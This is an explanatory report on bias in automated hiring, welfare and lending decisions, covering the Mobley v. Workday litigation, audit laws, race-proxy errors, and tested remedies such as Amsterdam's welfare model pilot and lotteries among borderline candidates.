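Federal employment law applies to employers and defines the term to include their agents. Lin ruled that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates or choosing whom to interview. It makes no difference whether a person or software carries out the task.

At a hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor whose tool screened out graduates of historically Black colleges without the employers' knowledge. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be.

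The ruling doesn't cover every software company. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the company that sold the spreadsheet isn't an agent, because the employer chose the rule. Lin also held that Mobley hadn't shown that Workday was an employment agency, since he found the jobs himself. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because a company can know that its tool disadvantages a group without intending that result.

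Lin found only that Workday would have acted as an agent if its software worked as Mobley described. Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false and that its customers keep full control of their hiring. The case also leaves open who is responsible when a vendor's product relies on another company's language model.

### A collective of older applicants

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age-discrimination claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 onwards and were "denied employment recommendations". This means that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and either passed the result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

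One of the features, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A "low" could count as a denied recommendation, but Lin told the two sides to work out the exact cutoff.

Workday argued that employers choose whether to turn these features on, and that any effect would differ between employers. Lin answered that everyone in the collective had allegedly faced the same "unified policy", the use of Workday's recommendation system. An overall disparity could support the claim even if some employers showed none. This reasoning could also hurt the plaintiffs, because a national figure could hide serious disparities in some positions.

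Members of the collective can ask the court to stop the alleged discrimination without proving that they would have got a job, because their alleged injury is that they had to compete on unequal terms. Their qualifications could still affect whether they receive damages.

The standard for this preliminary approval was low, and the approval directly allowed the plaintiffs only to notify other applicants. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period. That figure shows the platform's reach, but it includes applications that no AI feature assessed. In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to people whose applications had gone through the AI features of HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired. More than 15,000 people eventually joined.

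### Who holds the evidence

In 2025, Lin expected that Workday could retrieve the records needed to find these applicants, because its contracts let it access their data under a court order. She thought graduation years could often stand in for age. Getting records to prove the claim turned out to be harder.

In May 2026 another judge, Laurel Beeler, refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Beeler held that the contracts did not give Workday a legal right to obtain the data on demand. The plaintiffs had already asked organisations for data, and some had told them to get it from Workday.

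Beeler also ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned the tests in a public fact sheet, but that did not remove the protection. But she ordered the company to hand over reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools in its hiring.

In their law firm's summary for employers, Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests. A reasonable argument for keeping such tests private is that a company may decide not to test at all if it expects the results to become evidence. But rejected applicants then can't find out what the company knew.

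*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, which alleges that a vendor created profiles and scores of applicants without adequate disclosure. The suit relies instead on consumer-reporting law, which lets people see and dispute the reports that companies sell about them. If it succeeds, applicants could inspect their data without first proving discrimination.

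### The 2026 rulings and the motion to decertify

Workday also argued that the federal age-discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact, a view two federal appeals courts elsewhere had already taken. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026, HR Dive reported, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still disagree with her after the case ends.

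In June, Lin allowed claims under California's employment law to proceed. She held that the law could apply even to applicants who live outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman and colleagues write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that an agent is directly liable under that law for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove a case against each employer first.

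Lin also allowed a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma, who alleges that hiring tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools to hire its own staff. The plaintiffs had added both without permission, so the dismissals don't show whether either had merit.

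The plaintiffs then asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to decertify the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argued there was no evidence that its AI had assessed most of the 15,000 people who joined. It also said the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data contained no ages, and had declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

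Workday added that the plaintiffs described rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence in either direction, since most job applications end in rejection or silence. A better test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers.

The lack of age data is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, who have to prove their case. But it shows only that they haven't measured a disparity, which they couldn't do with the records they had obtained. Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she decertifies the collective, its members would have to sue individually, which most of them probably couldn't afford. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

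### New York City's audit law

Regular audits could reveal a disparity before anyone sues. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit must report the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If a tool scores candidates, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median.

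The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, which are two of the three grounds in Mobley's original claim. It also has no pass mark, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it might then be sued under other laws.

Auditors may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. This helps employers with few applicants, but the combined ratio may not be accurate for any of them. Sarah Bana, who worked on the pymetrics study, told HR Dive that buyers tend to take audits at face value.

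Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors. An employer whose recruiters consider a score alongside other information can decide that its tool is out of scope, even though the recruiters may follow the score closely, as participants did in the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues.

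Few audits are public. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the other 373 may have broken the law, while others may not have used a tool it covers. Outsiders can't tell which, because in both cases the employer publishes nothing.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller concluded that the city's enforcement was "ineffective" in its first two years. According to Mills, the auditors found that staff had misrouted complaints and reviewed published audits only superficially. The city agency had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, but the auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. It can fine an employer up to $1,500 for each repeat violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate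 violation.

### When auditors estimate race

Auditors can't compare groups unless they know who belongs to each one. American lenders generally may not ask applicants about race except for mortgages, and many job applicants don't report it. Auditors and regulators therefore often estimate race from people's surnames and addresses. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, examine the most common method, which calculates:

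P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / sum of the same product over all groups

Suppose everyone is either Black or white, and 40% of people with a certain surname are Black. An applicant with that surname lives in an area that is home to 0.03% of all Black people and 0.01% of all white people. The estimated chance that she is Black is 0.4 × 0.03 / (0.4 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.01), or 67%. An auditor who assigns everyone to the likelier group would count her as Black and be wrong about one in three people who share her surname and area.

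Errors in an auditor's race labels mix the groups together and can hide a disparity. Suppose an employer accepts 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. If 20% of the applicants labelled Black are really white, and 10% of those labelled white are really Black, the estimated acceptance rates are 48% for Black applicants and 58.5% for white applicants. The estimated ratio is 0.82, so the employer appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

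Other mistakes can exaggerate a disparity. Suppose 700 white and 300 Black people apply to the same employer. The auditor labels the 100 Black applicants who live outside mostly Black areas as white, and labels everyone else correctly. The employer accepts 55% of those 100 and 40% of the other 200 Black applicants, so its true rate for Black applicants is still 45%. The auditor would report 40% for Black applicants and 59% for white ones, a ratio of 0.67.

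Xin and colleagues found both kinds of distortion when they linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car insurance prices in their ZIP codes. Distortion occurred even when the method's overall accuracy was high, because its errors depended on an area's racial make-up and economic conditions, which were also related to prices. An auditor therefore can't assume that the true disparity is at least as large as the estimate.

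New York City doesn't let auditors use inferred race. This avoids errors in guessing race, but it leaves out everyone who chose not to report theirs, and their results may differ from those of people who did.

### The dispute over disparate-impact liability

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules (Executive Order 14281). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley earlier in his case, citing its guidance on adverse impact from hiring software. It has since deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

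An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under laws that allow them. But the commission can investigate an employer and demand records without first persuading a court to certify a class. Its retreat therefore leaves more of the enforcement to applicants, who have the least access to data.

The order's main argument is that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to balance their workforces by race, when the law should protect individuals from unequal treatment. The employer in the earlier example, which accepts 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from another, could satisfy the four-fifths rule by accepting three more people from the second group or rejecting four more from the first. Either would be easier than redesigning its tests, and both would treat some people differently because of their group. Critics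 also object that an employer may be held responsible for gaps that began in schools or neighbourhoods it had no control over.

Defenders reply that the law doesn't require equal results, because employers can justify tests that the job requires. Federal law has also banned employers from adjusting test scores by race since 1991, so the lawful response to an unjustified disparity is a better test. In the health-cost study, for example, a better label reduced a racial disparity even though the model did not use race.

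Disparate-impact liability is easier to defend for software than for human judgement, because an employer can run several versions of a model on the same applications and see whether one works as well with less disparate impact. Without that liability, applicants would usually have to prove intent, and the claims of intentional discrimination in Mobley v. Workday failed for lack of evidence that Workday meant to discriminate. The worry that liability encourages hidden quotas is still reasonable, because outsiders may not notice if an employer quietly changes a few decisions.

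### State rules and the European AI Act

Some American states have strengthened their rules while federal agencies retreat. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut employers have not been able to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing out that they used an automated tool. The provision is part of SB 5, which Mills describes as stricter on employer liability than any comparable state law. The state's human rights commission may take an employer's bias tests into account, but testing doesn't guarantee protection. Duties to tell people about the tools begin in October 2027.

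Since January 2026, Illinois has banned AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions. In California, regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems and can treat a vendor as an employer's agent. They also require employers to keep records from these systems for four years, which could help later plaintiffs.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state postponed the law to June 2026, then replaced it that May with SB 26-189, which applies from January 2027.

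The European Union's AI Act requires developers to check high-risk systems before selling them. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Developers must assess risks, examine their training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The act also lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which could reduce the need to estimate such data.

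These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to move the date for these uses to 2 December 2027. Existing EU laws on discrimination and data protection apply in the meantime.

The act makes developers and users responsible for individual systems. It doesn't require anyone to find out whether several approved systems reject the same people. An employer could therefore meet every duty and still contribute to systemic rejection.

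### Public agencies and missing figures

One automated rule in a government benefit programme can exclude people across a whole country. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to people with no income or other grant. Regulations in April 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases made the results of automated checks final, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The checks searched government databases and applicants' bank accounts. They could count any deposit as income, even a loan or money the applicant had received for someone else.

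The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start of the grant to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government estimated that 18.3 million people were in the target group. The new regulations also lowered the income limit, so the checks didn't cause the whole fall.

In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for August 2026. The case relied partly on a constitutional right to social assistance, so it didn't depend on showing that one racial group did worse than another. This makes it a useful model for challenging harm to poor people, whom most discrimination laws don't protect as a group. American plaintiffs can't copy it directly, because the US Constitution has no such right.

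A government may answer questions without publishing the figures needed to find a disparity. In October 2026 the British member of parliament Ben Spencer asked how many benefit claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023. He also asked how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic, a legal term that covers age, disability, race and sex, among others. The Department for Work and Pensions replied without giving rates for any group, saying that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026).

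The word "directly" still allows a model to select claims for review by staff, who then decide whether to investigate. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that the department had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in a machine-learning system that helped vet claims for benefit advances. A claimant whose claim was selected would want to know how often officials check people like her and how often they find anything wrong, but only the department has the records to work that out.

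## Which remedies have been tested, and what they achieved

Researchers have tested most remedies for biased screening on past records or in simulations, where several worked. When Amsterdam tried one on real welfare applicants, the bias reversed and the city abandoned its model. Remedies that act on whole markets, such as variety among vendors, are still mostly proposals.

### Scoring applications on stated criteria

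The most direct remedy for a biased label is to replace it with a better one, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they used illness instead of health costs. An admissions office may have no better label than its own past scores, so Isley and colleagues changed the features instead. According to their rule, a model passes on label bias only to the extent that its features reveal group membership. If the features stay the same when an applicant's apparent gender changes from male to female, the model cannot reproduce a bias that depends only on gender.

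The researchers worked with admissions officers to list 396 criteria for judging applications. Of these, 335 came from transcripts (such as grades in calculus), 39 from recommendation letters, 14 from essays and eight from résumés. A language model scored every application on each criterion. The researchers then trained a model on these scores, which they call a rubric embedding, using the same artificially biased labels as before. A second model could identify an applicant's gender from the rubric scores with an AUC of 61.7%, compared with 99.6% from the full text.

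They compared this approach with three established ones.

| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Replaces names, pronouns and other gendered words with neutral ones | Gender still predictable, with an AUC of 81.3% |
| Orthogonalisation | Strips out whatever is correlated with gender | Moderate bias and a lower-scoring class than with the rubric |
| Marginalisation | Averages the scores of a male and a female version of each application | No bias in the gender-swap test, but far fewer women and a weaker class than with the rubric |
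| Rubric embedding | Keeps only the stated criteria | Almost no bias, and the most gender-balanced and highest-scoring class |

Marginalisation did badly because it removed the full-text model's slight preference for women, which had probably made up for relevant information missing from the text features.

As the researchers increased the artificial advantage for men, the share of women in the full-text model's top 20% fell almost to zero. The rubric model avoided this. However, a model that used both the full text and the rubric predicted the biased labels more accurately than the rubric model did, and the true scores less accurately. An employer that tested the models only against its own biased records would therefore choose the combined model over the better rubric model.

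The test favoured the rubric because Isley and colleagues treated the officers' original scores as the truth and built the criteria from the guide officers had used to give those scores. The data also came from only one master's programme. A rubric can't remove a bias that runs through its criteria. When the researchers simulated an advantage for economics, business and engineering graduates, most of whom were men, the quality of the admitted class fell because the rubric included applicants' degree subjects. The method mainly requires staff time, since the researchers had to watch officers work and revise the criteria repeatedly.

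An organisation also has to know whether biased labels are its main problem. Ceccon and colleagues propose a "data bias profile", a set of measurements of underrepresentation, label bias and proxies, to help developers choose a remedy. They describe it as a proof of concept.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two models can be equally accurate but accept different people. Suppose that groups A and B each contain 50 qualified and 50 unqualified applicants.

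| | Model 1, group A | Model 1, group B | Model 2, group A | Model 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people accepted | 45 | 30 | 40 | 38 |
| Unqualified people accepted | 10 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Mistakes | 15 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Selection rate | 55% | 35% | 50% | 46% |

Each model makes 40 mistakes among 200 people, so both are 80% accurate, but the impact ratio is 0.64 for the first and 0.92 for the second. American lawyers call the second model a less discriminatory alternative, and the existence of one can decide a disparate-impact case. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that developers can almost always find such a model with some effort, though they can rarely find the least discriminatory one.

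The simplest search is to train the same kind of model many times. Training involves random choices, such as which records to learn from, so each attempt produces a slightly different model. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, using three public datasets on income, employment and mortgages and three standard types of model. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20% between the most and least discriminatory models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. In the worst case, choosing the model with the smallest gap would have reduced accuracy by about 5%.

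A developer also needs to know when to stop. Hays and colleagues recommend training another model only while:

chance that it beats the best so far × average improvement if it does > cost of training it / value of one unit of improvement

The left-hand side shrinks as the search goes on. After 60 independent attempts, the chance that the next model is the best so far is 1 in 61, or 1.6%. If a new best model typically narrows the gap by half a percentage point, the expected gain from one more attempt is 0.008 points. In the experiments, gains fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 attempts, and sooner in several cases. The paper's main contribution is a method for calculating an upper limit on the remaining gain, which a company can use to show a court that it searched enough.

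Millions of training runs would have cost about $165 in rented computing. But each model was trained on a sample drawn from 3,000 records. A lender's files are much larger, so the search would cost more. Hays and colleagues also expect models trained on those files to differ less from one another, so the search would reduce disparity less. The chosen model's low disparity may also be partly due to luck in the test data, so a developer should check it on new applicants.

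### What lenders do with such searches

American lenders have looked for less discriminatory models for years. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about the practice. Most described removing one feature at a time, retraining the model and checking whether the disparity shrinks, which is a much narrower search than random retraining allows. A few described building thousands of models and choosing the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best.

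Business managers usually decide whether to accept the result, and many of them tolerate almost no loss of performance. One vendor described modellers who argued that "a .000001 change in the AUC is meaningfully different". Another pointed out that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, so they should tolerate a similar loss for fairness.

Lenders also make the search harder by keeping information about race from the people who build the models, to avoid any suggestion that race influenced a model's design. A modeller may learn that a model failed the disparity test without seeing the results, and then has to guess what to change. One lender gives modellers a tool that estimates disparity but limits how often they can use it, in case they work out applicants' race from repeated runs.

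In one test that participants described, a lender compared each group's predicted default rate with its historical rate and considered the model low-risk if the gap had not grown. If the historical records contain a label biased by past discrimination, a model that reproduces that bias perfectly will pass.

Participants said they did these searches mainly because bank regulators inspect lenders regularly, without waiting for a complaint. They worried less about private lawsuits. However, the federal consumer-finance regulator has since removed disparate impact from its main lending regulation. The interviews don't show how many more people got loans because of the searches. Comparing approvals at several lenders before and after a search could answer that, but the lenders hold the data.

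### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model

Amsterdam designed its Smart Check model to replace the first stage of screening, in which caseworkers decide which welfare applications need investigation. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and avoid the discrimination found in Rotterdam. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and excluded gender, nationality and age.

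Amsterdam gave reporters its welfare fraud model and ran their tests on the city's confidential data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the following results for the first version of the model. An application was "wrongly flagged" if the model flagged it but it did not need investigation.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
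|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows the opposite. The same conflict between fairness tests arose with credit scores. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers had a different bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

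To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose investigators had found problems with 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones. If each of the 60 non-Western cases with problems counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 counts as 1.25, the totals are 50 and 50. Reversing the weights for the Western group also gives 50 and 50, so the two groups have equal rates of problems in the weighted training data.

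On past applications, this reweighting removed most of the gap between nationalities. In internal tests, the model also appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for one characteristic could leave unfairness towards smaller groups, such as migrant women.

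### What happened in Amsterdam's pilot

The city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and the bias by nationality had turned against Dutch applicants. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems.

The excess investigations probably occurred because problem cases were overrepresented in the training data. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. If half of the training cases and only 7% of live applications had problems, a score of 0.56 would correspond to an actual risk of about 9%. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

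The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The test statistic would be 1.4, below the 1.96 needed for significance. With rates of 25% and 30.5%, it would be 2.5, which is significant. Lighthouse Reports also found that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, though the differences did not change the overall findings.

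In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a model with such a bias. The project manager had wanted another 12 months of testing. The city research site openresearch.amsterdam instead describes the pilot's results as positive and attributes the decision to the city council's concerns. The detailed figures and Groot Wassink's explanation, which indicate that the model failed, are better evidence than the site's account.

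A council of welfare recipients and advocates had opposed the project from early on as disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Officials estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. They had hoped it would save €2.4 million a year. The city then returned to using caseworkers, whose bias against women and Dutch nationals it had measured but not corrected. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias, according to the Pulitzer Center.

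The trial shows that a correction can work on past cases and still fail on new ones. The city tested only one method, briefly and with a badly chosen cut-off, so the result doesn't mean that every such correction will fail.

### Lotteries among borderline candidates

An employer can also keep its model and change how it chooses among people with similar scores. Creel and Hellman suggested adding randomness so that a shared algorithm would not keep rejecting the same people. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) develop the idea in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*.

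Jain and colleagues borrow from the philosopher John Broome, who argued that fairness requires giving people a chance in proportion to the strength of their claim. If one kidney is available and two patients need it equally, a lottery is fair to both. If one patient's claim is slightly stronger, it would be odd for the other to have no chance. With one place and three candidates whose claims measure 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, a weighted lottery gives them chances of 45%, 40% and 15%. Jain and colleagues add that a model's estimates of people's claims are uncertain, so a strict ranking treats small and possibly mistaken differences as decisive.

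A narrower lottery, limited to borderline candidates, would be easier for employers to accept. Suppose 100 people apply to four employers, all of which use the same ranking and interview the top 40. The other 60 get no interview anywhere. If one employer instead interviews the top 30 and draws ten more at random from the 20 ranked 31st to 50th, then on average five of those ranked 41st to 50th get an interview they would otherwise have missed. The people ranked 31st to 40th can still get interviews from the other three.

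| Employers that hold their own lottery | Average number of people with no interview |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| One | 55 |
| Two | 52.5 |
| Three or four | 51.25 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first employer or two. The lotteries must be separate. If a vendor made one draw for all four employers, 60 people would again get no interview. The 50 lowest-ranked people gain nothing either way, so the method can't help a group if a biased label has pushed its scores far below the cut-off.

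The employer may lose few good candidates. If 62% of people ranked 31st to 40th would do well in the job, compared with 58% of those ranked 41st to 50th, the employer replaces an average of five people from the first group with people from the second. The expected loss is 0.2 good candidates out of 40.

Hedden and Raghavan object that an extra interview is often worth little to someone who still doesn't get the job, though they concede that it can provide practice and encouragement. A lottery also creates no new jobs. Public opinion is another obstacle. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites 2024 research in which people strongly disliked deliberate randomness in automated decisions. Schools have used lotteries to allocate places, and hospitals have used them to allocate scarce treatments, but Jain and colleagues base their case for lotteries in automated hiring on argument and mathematics,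 without a trial at employers.

### Choosing some candidates in order to learn

A lottery gives borderline people a chance whether or not the employer learns much from them. An exploring algorithm instead favours candidates whose estimates are uncertain. Suppose a model estimates a 12% chance of success for one applicant, give or take 1 point, and 10% for another, give or take 5. An ordinary model ranks the first one higher. An exploring model adds the uncertainty to each estimate and compares 13% with 15%, so it selects the second for interview. If similar applicants do well, later estimates for them will rise. If not, the uncertainty shrinks and the model stops favouring them.

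In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman tested an exploring algorithm on past applications for professional jobs at a large American company. It would have raised the share of Black and Hispanic people among those selected for interview from about a tenth to nearly a quarter. It would also have selected people with a better chance of being hired than those the company's recruiters chose. Standard models improved hiring rates too, but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

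This evidence is stronger than the evidence for lotteries because it uses a real company's applicants. But the study was a simulation, and the researchers had to estimate what would have happened to applicants the company never interviewed. They also counted applicants as successful if the company made them an offer, so the measure could reflect interviewers' biases. An employer that explores must interview some people who turn out to be unsuitable, though better choices later partly make up for this.

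Exploration may be harder when everyone uses one model. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate, and they consider this one of the better objections to monoculture.

### Removing records from view

Many American states and cities restrict employers' use of credit reports or delay questions about criminal records. These laws can help people with bad records but hurt people with clean ones. Suppose that 10% of applicants from group A and 25% from group B have a criminal record, and that an employer rejects anyone whose chance of having one is above 15%. If the employer can ask about records, it accepts 90% of A and 75% of B. If it can't ask and judges applicants by their group's rate instead, it accepts everyone from A and nobody from B. Judging applicants by their group is illegal, but it is hard to detect in a single decision.

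Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 invented job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws there removed questions about criminal records from application forms. Among employers that had asked about records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more afterwards. The question had also harmed applicants with records, since employers that asked it called back applicants without a record 63% more often than those with one.

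Bartik and Nelson (2016), in *Credit Reports as Résumés*, estimated that state bans on employers' credit checks reduced the rate at which Black job-seekers found work by about 7% to 15%. Black workers hired after a ban were also 3 percentage points more likely to leave or lose the job, which suggests that employers had matched workers to jobs less well. One explanation for the fall in hiring is that credit reports had helped some Black applicants overcome employers' low expectations. The results for white and Hispanic workers were less clear.

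Later researchers have disputed how far these findings extend. Doleac and Hansen had estimated from a national survey that laws delaying questions about criminal records reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree. After correcting errors in the dates of the laws, Burton and Wasser still found a similar result in that survey, but no longer found a clear effect in a much larger one. Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison found that bans on credit checks helped unemployed people in financial difficulty find work, as intended.

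The studies can all be right, because they measure different people and outcomes. Agan and Starr's experiment is the most convincing evidence that some employers guess at applicants' records when they can't ask about them, but it measured callbacks, not hires. A law that hides records should therefore be tested for its effects on applicants with clean records as well as on those it is meant to help. Employers could also replace the hidden record with better evidence, such as a work sample, which would give them less reason to guess.

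### Audits, access and variety across the market

No single employer can fix a pattern that many employers produce together. The market-level measure with the best evidence is auditing each position separately, which Bommasani and colleagues have shown finds disparities that a pooled audit misses. It also shows which jobs to examine first. After correction for chance findings, 16.7% of pymetrics's computing and mathematical positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 3.1% of its sales positions. But the study tested only detection, and nobody has reported whether employers changed those models or whether more Black applicants then passed the screening. Small employers would also seldom have enough applicants to audit each position separately.

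Bommasani and colleagues want governments to create ways for independent researchers to study hiring systems. Their own agreement with pymetrics gave them such access, but the company signed it voluntarily, and the access ended in December 2025. Amsterdam offers another model, in which the organisation keeps the personal data and runs outsiders' tests itself. This protects privacy, but it takes time and requires outsiders to trust the results. A legal right of access would also cover companies with something to hide, but in hiring it is still a proposal.

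Variety among vendors has the weakest support as a remedy. Creel and Hellman suggested making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a sector of hiring or lending. That would prevent identical decisions, but it would not stop competing products from sharing a bias. In the test by Bone and colleagues, models from ten developers jointly rejected 17.3% of candidates, and eight of the ten became less favourable to older people after post-training.

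Using a variety of algorithms may also leave applicants worse off. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* cites a model in which a shared algorithm makes employers worse off but applicants better off on average. A regulator could require vendors to show that their models make different mistakes, instead of counting companies, but would need every vendor's scores for the same applicants.
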